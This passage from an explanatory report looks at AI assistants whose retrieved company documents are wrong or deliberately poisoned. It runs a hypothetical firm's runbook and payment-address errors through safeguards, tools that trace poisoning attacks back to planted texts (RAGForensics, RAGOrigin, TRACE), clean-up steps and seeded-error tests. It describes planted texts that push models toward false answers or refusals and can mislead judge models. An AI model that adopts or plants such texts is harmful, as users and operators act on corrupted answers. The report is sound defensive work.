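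The closest evidence on what a poor document does in an emergency comes from first aid. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on a collection of first-aid questions and answers. They tested it on 41 new questions with reference answers that followed the Australian and New Zealand guidelines, and four larger models scored the results from 0 to 5. One version of the system first retrieved the most similar question and answer from the training examples.

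Retrieval raised the average score from 2.34 to 2.51, a difference too small to confirm statistically, but some answers changed much more. Four improved by 1.25 to 1.75 points, and four got worse by 0.75 to 1 point. According to Salvi and colleagues, the result depended on whether the retrieved example followed the guidelines. They had switched retrieval off for seven topics where the collection had gaps or potentially misleading examples, so a system without that precaution might do more harm.

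Many of the unsuitable examples may have been out of scope rather than false. For a choking adult, the Australian and New Zealand guidelines require back blows followed by chest thrusts. Chest thrusts appear once in the 4,441 training answers, while abdominal thrusts, which these guidelines reject, appear 41 times. Several other countries' guidelines recommend abdominal thrusts. A first-aid assistant therefore has to identify which country's rules apply, just as Larkfield's assistant has to identify which server a runbook describes.

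None of these experiments gave a model a deliberately wrong emergency procedure. A search of recent preprints on medicine, aviation, nuclear power and industrial control found no such test, although medical journals or unpublished company trials may contain one. The closest medical result comes from Ahmed and colleagues' study of stale documents, but its questions covered treatment guidance rather than emergency steps.

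Wrong procedures exist in these industries. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), which does not involve AI assistants, lists events at nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. In one, the procedure lacked a verification step for an isolation valve that then failed to operate. In another, an error in the procedure caused a protection switch to be mistimed. If procedures in such a tightly regulated industry contain these errors, a company wiki will contain more.

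A proper test would give capable models a procedure with two steps swapped and count how often they object. General knowledge might help them notice the error, because saving data before cutting the power is good practice everywhere. But the aviation results suggest that some of their objections would be wrong for the particular system, so the test should also count objections to correct procedures.

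### How runbooks change after incidents

Engineers learn from incidents where a runbook fell short, but they often don't write it down. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes two agents at Amazon Web Services that try to capture this knowledge. When a ticket arrives, the first agent searches the runbooks, examines logs if necessary and posts advice, typically within 36 seconds. Once engineers have resolved the problem, the second agent compares that advice with what they did and suggests edits to the runbooks. Engineers decide which edits to adopt.

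The study ran for 17 weeks with eight engineers and 232 tickets, and the comparison agent joined for the last nine weeks. D'Antonio and Xie wanted to know whether the system shortened incidents and made the runbooks more specific, but neither effect is clear. The average time to resolve an automatic alarm fell from almost 13 days in the third week to less than one in the eighth, but in the second phase it varied between about one day and nine. The study had no control group. The researchers also scored how specific the documents were, based on how distinctive their words were. This score fell slightly in both phases, and they doubt that it measures much.

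The idea is still sound because it checks a runbook against what worked, not against another page. It can't help with a runbook that nobody has needed yet, and emergency procedures are probably among the least used.

*Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026) reanalysed the same collection to see how its wording changed. Over the 17 weeks, it grew from 57 to 78 documents, and engineers made 28 reviewed changes. The proportion of imperative verbs fell by 23.2%. Vague words such as "may" and "likely" became 9.7% more frequent, and words of obligation such as "required" and "never" 18.2% more frequent.

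D'Antonio and colleagues don't interpret these changes as better or worse, and they didn't check whether the steps were correct. A company could still track such counts for its emergency runbooks, because a program can compute them easily. A runbook that loses direct commands and gains vague words deserves a reader's attention, especially since an assistant could omit a "may" when it summarises the page.

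Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides. An internal study found that missing information accounted for 32.2% of the problems with them, broken links for 13.3% and incorrect instructions for 11.2%. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write new guides from the company's records of past incidents.

To prevent invented commands, FixItFlow may use only commands it can copy character by character from engineers' comments. If a comment mentions a restart without giving the command, the guide must leave the command out too. Of 26 engineers who rated the guides, 61.5% rated their clarity positively, but only 42.3% did so for factual accuracy and 23.1% for completeness. Of the 13 who answered whether they would adopt the guide with minor edits, none said yes.

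A guide copied exactly from engineers' comments can still be wrong, because a comment may record a command that failed or one that worked only on last year's system. Unnikrishnan and colleagues also credit the generated guides with a 2.3-fold reduction in the time engineers took to resolve incidents. But the comparison covers incidents linked to troubleshooting guides, and the paper gives no evidence that FixItFlow wrote those guides. Guides may also be more common for familiar problems, which are easier to fix.

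A survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, ranks operational documents by how far an agent should trust them and how easily they go stale. Approved policies and signed system configuration records are authoritative. Runbooks, tickets and incident reports are only advisory, because their steps may be stale or incomplete. Chat logs and outside documents are untrusted. They can suggest an explanation, but an agent must not make changes based on them without an independent check. When an agent is about to make a change, the search should favor recent and authoritative sources.

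This ranking works well for Larkfield's version number and payment address, which are both in configuration records, but less well for the shutdown procedure, because no configuration record gives the order of the steps. Larkfield could treat a runbook as authoritative once an experienced operator has approved it and the team has rehearsed it, and return it to advisory status whenever the system changes. Trust would then depend on what people have checked as well as on the type of document.

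### Safeguards before the operator acts

No experiment compares the main safeguards for emergency procedures, so most of the case for them rests on reasoning.

Larkfield's assistant could show approved procedures verbatim. The model would choose a runbook to fit the question, and ordinary software would display it with the system's name and the approval date at the top. This would prevent the model from joining two versions, dropping a warning or adding a step. The model could still choose the wrong runbook, so the name and date are there to help the operator notice.

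Verbatim display would reproduce the saboteur's edit, but Larkfield can prevent that with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of a runbook. When somebody approves a runbook, software computes its hash and stores it where wiki editors can't change it. If the page no longer matches its hash, the assistant shows the last approved copy and alerts the page's owner. This is one of the few checks that would catch the swapped steps. It can't detect a mistake in the approved text or a change in the system since approval, so runbooks still need owners and expiry dates.

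A fixed text is also less helpful when the right step depends on conditions. *AutoGraph* (2025) notes that the computer-based procedures that replaced paper ones in nuclear plants still have trouble with complex conditional logic, and many suit human readers better than software. Larkfield could let the model help an operator find the right branch of a runbook, as long as the screen shows the whole runbook beside the model's suggestion.

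A second person's approval makes most sense at steps that nobody can undo. The approver should look at the system instead of the runbook. In the database repair, checking whether South holds a complete copy would expose the error before anyone erased North, while rereading the assistant's answer might not. If two engineers would each notice a wrong step half the time, a quarter of the wrong steps would get past both when they judge independently, but up to half would when both trust the same page. Waiting for a second engineer takes time, so Larkfield should approve as much as possible in advance and keep someone on call for the rest.

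A small model is a poor substitute for the second person. Salvi and colleagues had their first-aid model check its own answers and replace unsafe ones with a general safety message. The average score hardly changed, from 2.34 to 2.32. The number of answers that all four judges considered unsafe fell from four to two, but the number flagged by at least one judge stayed at nine of 41. A larger or independent model might do better.

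Dry runs test the procedure. If the team rehearsed the altered shutdown on a test system, the waiting orders would disappear and somebody would ask why. This works only if the test system has orders waiting, because with an empty queue the original and altered runbooks produce the same result. The team should also call every phone number in the runbook during the rehearsal.

The simulated cockpit in *AeroCopilotBench* shows what an automatic dry run would need. Yuan and colleagues wrote down what each control does and under which conditions, along with 259 safety rules for the 73 tasks. They accepted a task only if a program that did nothing scored zero and a reference solution reached every goal without breaking a rule. Larkfield could similarly test each edited runbook in a simulation of its warehouse system. Building the simulation would take a lot of work, so it is probably worthwhile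 only for the most dangerous procedures. Engineers who know the system have to write the rules, because a simulation whose rules were copied from a faulty runbook would not catch the runbook's errors.

Limits on an agent's authority reduce the harm when these checks fail. Bilal and colleagues describe four levels of authority: reading and summarising only, investigating with read-only tools, proposing or carrying out limited changes, and running the system continuously. Each level has its own permitted tools and checks that the agent can't bypass. Of the 13 working systems in the survey, five could propose or make limited changes. None had been tested on the complete sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and reversal. A company that lets an agent carry out emergency steps today therefore has little evidence to rely on.

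The Meta incident shows that limiting an agent to advice isn't enough. The agent changed no settings, but a person following its advice did. Larkfield should therefore also build interlocks into the equipment, which are controls that block an action until a condition holds. If an interlock kept the storage from powering off while orders were waiting, the swapped steps would fail for both agents and people, even with the error still in the runbook. Operators would need a way to override the interlock in a fire, and it would be sensible to require a second person for that. Amazon's account of a mistake that spread too far suggests a similar limit, applying each change to a small part of the system before the rest.

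The last safeguard is an offline copy of the runbook, because the failure that makes people need it may also take down the wiki and the assistant. Salvi and colleagues ran a model on a phone in airplane mode, and it produced a complete answer in about 15 seconds on average. But the best version of their system scored only 2.51 out of 5, and none of its 41 answers got full marks from any judge. They do not consider it ready for emergency use. For a known procedure, a saved copy of the approved text is faster and more reliable than a small model's version of it.

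Offline copies go out of date, and nobody can correct a printout remotely. Each copy should show its approval date, and devices should update their copies automatically when somebody approves a new version. A device that accepts only approved versions would also have kept the correct shutdown steps after the saboteur changed the wiki. Operators therefore need to know in advance whether to follow the offline copy or the wiki if they differ.

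## Tracing a wrong answer to its source, removing the error and testing the system

Some wrong answers get past every safeguard, and someone then has to trace them to their source. At Larkfield, a bookkeeper notices that three days of orders from the new checkout program are missing from the bank statement. The program has been sending payments to pay-test, an address its developer got from the assistant.

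### From the answer back to the edit

The investigator works backwards from the answer, and each step depends on a record that the system must have kept.

| Step | What the investigator finds | What the system must have logged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The assistant gave the developer host pay-test, port 8443 | The question, the full answer, the user and the time |
| Prompt | The address was in the text the model received, so the model didn't invent it | The complete prompt, the model's version and its settings |
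| Chunks | The address was in the first of four chunks | Each chunk's identifier, rank and position in the prompt |
| Page | The chunk came from the guide for new staff | The page and page version behind each chunk, and when the software indexed it |
| Edit | Somebody pasted the line without the heading "Test system" | Every earlier version of the page |
| Author | An engineer explains that the line came from the payments page | The account behind each edit, and ideally a note of where the text came from |

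In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) log both the ranked search results and the chunks that went into the prompt. The two lists can differ because software may shorten the results to fit the prompt. An investigator with only the search results might blame a page that the model never received. This logging needs no extra model calls.

Asking the question again is a poor substitute for a log, because the wiki, the index or the model may have changed since the first answer. Larkfield also has to keep its logs long enough, because a rounding error found at the annual audit is hard to trace if the system deletes its logs after 90 days. The logs may contain customers' details and passwords, so few people should have access to them.

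The last two steps often don't identify a culprit. The page with database version 12 has no wrong edit in its history, and the saboteur may have used a colleague's account to swap the shutdown steps. The investigator should check every other edit from that account.

### Automated tracing

A person can read four chunks in a few minutes, but software becomes useful when a prompt contains 50 chunks or when users report wrong answers every day. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) divides tracing methods into those that find the part of the prompt behind a statement and those that find the responsible documents.

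Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, hides parts of the logged prompt and runs the model again:

1. It hides the wrong answer's wording in the highest-ranked chunk that contains it. If the wrong answer disappears, the search is over.
2. Otherwise it hides up to five chunks, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the wrong answer most.
3. It does the same with up to five sentences in that chunk, and then with shorter phrases.
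4. It keeps shortening the chosen phrase for as long as hiding it still suppresses the answer.

Copies make the source harder to find, because if two chunks contain pay-test, hiding either one may not change the answer. RAGCharacter therefore leaves the first phrase hidden and repeats the search, but by default it stops after three rounds, so it could miss a fourth copy. It is also designed for wrong answers whose wording appears in a chunk, so it may not trace the refund port 8444, which the model inferred from an old note and which no chunk contains.

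*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool, RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report of a question and its wrong answer. The tool retrieves the top-k texts for the question, and a language model judges whether each one steers a reader towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The tool removes the texts that do and searches again until it has found k texts that don't. In tests with three attacks on three question collections, it classified 97.4–99.6% of the texts correctly.

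The judge doesn't assess whether a text is true, so RAGForensics might also work on honest errors, but letting it delete pages would be dangerous. It could flag Larkfield's payments page along with the guide, since both contain the pay-test line. If it then deleted both, the test team would lose a correct page.

Largely the same team, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, then developed RAGOrigin, which looks beyond the top-k from the start. A wrong text just below the cut-off would otherwise move up once somebody removed the ones above it. RAGOrigin runs the model on successive groups of k texts until only half of the groups tested have reproduced the wrong answer. It then gives each text in those groups a score:

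responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3.

Similarity compares the embeddings of the text and the question. Relevance measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and influence measures how probable the text makes the wrong answer. The tool puts all three scores on a common scale, averages them, divides the texts into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and flags the high-scoring group.

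The table shows the share of texts that each of three tools classified correctly on one question collection, Natural Questions. ContextCite is a general tool for finding the parts of a prompt that support an answer.

| Tool | Planted texts that give a false answer | Planted texts that make the model refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 71% | 68% |
| RAGForensics | 97% | 31% |
| RAGOrigin | 99% | 100% |

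RAGForensics failed in the last column because those texts contain instructions that mislead its judge. Factual contamination is closer to the texts in the middle column, where RAGForensics and RAGOrigin did almost equally well. RAGOrigin also stayed at 98% or above when users reported the wrong answer in their own words, when the corpus had gained ten relevant texts per question since the error, and when the attacker had deleted every text with the right answer, much as Larkfield's saboteur overwrote the correct runbook. A trace took about two seconds on eight data-centre processors.

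### Tracing by token influence

In June 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, presented TRACE, which needs no user report. It examines the retrieved documents before the model answers and looks for words that have a strong influence on the model in several documents at once. It works with tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. The influence of token i is

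influence(i) = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | document)‖,

where y is a target phrase and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. A high value means that a small change to the token's embedding would strongly change the probability of the phrase.

1. With a stock phrase that introduces an answer as the target, TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each document. It leaves out punctuation, very common words and words from the question.
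2. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that occur in at least three or four documents, depending on the setting.
3. It makes each remaining phrase the new target and finds the three most influential tokens in each document.
4. It raises an alarm if any of these tokens recurs in enough documents. The recurring tokens often belong to the planted answer.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open-weight models and the three question collections from the PoisonedRAG study. They planted five documents per question, and the system retrieved five documents for each. The most sensitive setting detected over 90% of attacks for nearly all the models, while the strictest setting kept false alarms below 10%. A balanced setting detected 88% of attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions.

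Suppose ten of Larkfield's 10,000 monthly questions retrieve a set of planted documents. The balanced setting would detect about nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 150 would be real. For this reason, Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screening step.

TRACE can also raise an alarm when genuine passages agree, as it did 39% of the time in 17 cases where at least three such passages supported the right answer. A well-kept wiki with the correct payment address on several pages could therefore trigger an alarm, while a single altered runbook would fall below the threshold. TRACE also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

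In a direct comparison, TRACE detected 95–100% of attacks and took 1 to 9 seconds per question, while RAGForensics detected 85–99% and took 5 to 17 seconds. The comparison favors TRACE because it ran TRACE at its most sensitive setting, did not report false alarms, and ran RAGForensics on small models instead of the GPT-4o-mini its developers had used. RAGForensics also has a different purpose, which is to explain an error that somebody has already noticed.

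### Planted texts and honest mistakes

The tests of all four tools used planted texts, and none measured how well a tool finds a page that is wrong because of neglect or a missing heading. The high accuracy figures may therefore not carry over to an ordinary wiki. RAGOrigin relies partly on planted texts matching the question unusually closely, which a neglected page may not do. It also divides the texts into two groups, so it will nearly always flag something, even if every text is correct.

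The RAGOrigin study includes a check for errors that no attacker caused. The tool gives the model the question without any documents, and if the model returns the same wrong answer, the tool attributes the error to the model. This correctly identified 97% of wrong answers that arose without an attack. But the check can miss a page that is itself wrong. If a page gives an outdated default port for a well-known program and the model gives the same port without documents, the tool attributes the error to the model and the page stays in the corpus.

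Somebody could also misuse a tracing tool by reporting a correct answer as wrong so that the tool removes the correct page. In the RAGOrigin paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person verify reports. A tracing tool should suggest pages for a person to check and never delete them by itself.

### What remains after the correction

Larkfield's engineers put pay-live into the guide for new staff and add the words "test system" to the line on the payments page. The assistant may still answer pay-test, just as Copilot kept using a deleted report in the study by RoyChowdhury and colleagues. The wrong address can survive in several places:

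| Place | Why the error survives there | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Other wiki pages | Nothing connects a copy to its original | Search for the exact address, then for passages on the same subject |
| Search index | The software hasn't refreshed it, or never removes old chunks | Delete the page's old chunks by their identifiers and index the page again |
| Stored answers | Some assistants reuse an earlier answer when a similar question arrives | Delete every stored answer that used the chunk |
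| Summaries | A program wrote them from the old page | Generate them again from the corrected page |
| Agent memory and instruction files | An agent saved the address as a fact or a rule | Search the saved entries and correct them |
| Pages based on the answer | An engineer pasted the answer into a new guide | Check what people wrote after they received the answer |

Searching the log by chunk identifier is safer than searching for "pay-test", because it finds every answer whose prompt contained the chunk. A search for "pay-test" would miss the refund address (host pay-test, port 8444) if an engineer had written down only the port.

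### An ordered clean-up

If Larkfield deleted the stored answers before it corrected the index, the system could store the wrong answer again the next time someone asked the question.

1. Stop the damage. Take the checkout program offline, hide the wrong chunk from the search and warn anyone who may be about to use the address.
2. Save the log entries, the page version and the index entries as evidence.
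3. Get the right value from the running system or from the team responsible for it.
4. Correct the page and its copies. Label true statements about another system instead of deleting them.
5. Delete the old chunks from the index and add the corrected ones.
6. Clear the stored answers, summaries and agent memories.
7. Find the people and programs that acted on the answer, and repair the results.
8. Ask the original question again in several wordings, and check the retrieved chunks as well as the answers. A correct answer may be luck if the wrong chunk is still in the prompt.

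When an error is dangerous, the seventh step should begin at once. If the assistant has given out the swapped shutdown steps, Larkfield should phone its operators before anyone edits the wiki.

The log lists the employees and agents that received an answer based on the chunk, and somebody can ask them what they did with it. This won't find a developer who got the address from a colleague, so Larkfield should also search its programs and settings for pay-test and check its network records for live programs that have connected to it. The bookkeeper then has to work out which customers received goods without paying.

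If tracing shows that the error came from the model's memory, there is no page to correct. In the RAGForensics paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correct text that the search will find for that question.

### A test with seeded errors

An organisation can measure how its assistant responds to wrong pages before they cause an incident. Larkfield copies its wiki and index, keeping the copy disconnected from the live assistant. It then adds known errors to the copy: outdated versions, addresses without their headings and procedures with swapped steps. Any agent in the test must have no access to live systems. Afterwards Larkfield deletes the copy, because a seeded error that reached the real wiki would contaminate it.

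The testers ask each question twice, once with the error in the copy and once without it. The model, the prompt and the search settings stay the same. They take the right answers from the running systems, not from the wiki. These results are invented:

| 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Reports a conflict | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the seeded errors | 88 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| With the seeded errors | 52 | 30 | 11 | 7 |

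The first row shows that four answers were wrong even without the seeded errors, so those errors can't account for all 30 wrong answers in the second row. Reporting only the 52% accuracy would also hide the 11 answers that warned the user. For the payment address, warning the user that two pages disagree is far better than confidently answering "pay-test".

The testers should also record whether the search returned the seeded chunk. Suppose it did for 54 questions, and the assistant repeated the false value in 27 of them. The retrieval factor is then 0.54 and the adoption factor 0.50, so Larkfield can see whether to work on the search or the model.

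Software can search the answers for an exact value such as "pay-test", but a person should read the matches because some may mention the value without endorsing it, as happened in Dahal and Xiong's experiment.

### How many questions the test needs

A test without a single wrong answer doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wrong answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

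(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 60, p = 1 − 0.951 = 0.049, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same result. One wrong answer in 60 raises the bound to 7.7%. To get the bound down to 1%, Larkfield would need 299 trials without a wrong answer.

In the invented figures for the four-factor chain, the wiki held a wrong statement for 400 of the month's questions. An error rate of 4.9% on those questions would mean about 20 wrong answers a month, so passing a 60-question test is weak reassurance for emergency procedures.

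The calculation also requires independent trials. If the testers plant six errors and ask about each in ten wordings, the ten answers about an error may all be right or all be wrong. In the worst case, the test has only six independent trials, and the upper bound is 39%. Testing 60 different errors with one question each is much more informative than asking 60 questions about one error.

The bound describes the whole system, including the search. If the search returned the seeded chunk for only 20 of the 60 questions, the model had 20 chances to repeat an error, and the upper bound for adoption is 14%. If the search never returned a seeded chunk, the test does not measure adoption. The testers should first confirm that the chunks are in the index and then give some of them directly to the model.

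### What the test misses

The results apply to errors like the ones Larkfield planted. Testers tend to choose mistakes they already know about, so the sample should include errors from past incidents and questions from the real log. Errors already in the wiki appear in both versions of the copy, so the comparison can't reveal them unless the answer key is right. A saboteur who knows the test can write an error unlike any in it.

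A test of single questions also misses errors that build up over time, such as a wrong answer that an agent saves and retrieves a month later. Larkfield should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search, because an old result may no longer hold.

The test ends when the system answers, so it can't measure how often people act on a wrong answer. Larkfield could run a drill in which engineers use the test copy to prepare a change on a practice system. Larkfield should tell them that some pages may be wrong, but the warning will probably make them more careful than usual, which would make the drill underestimate the risk.
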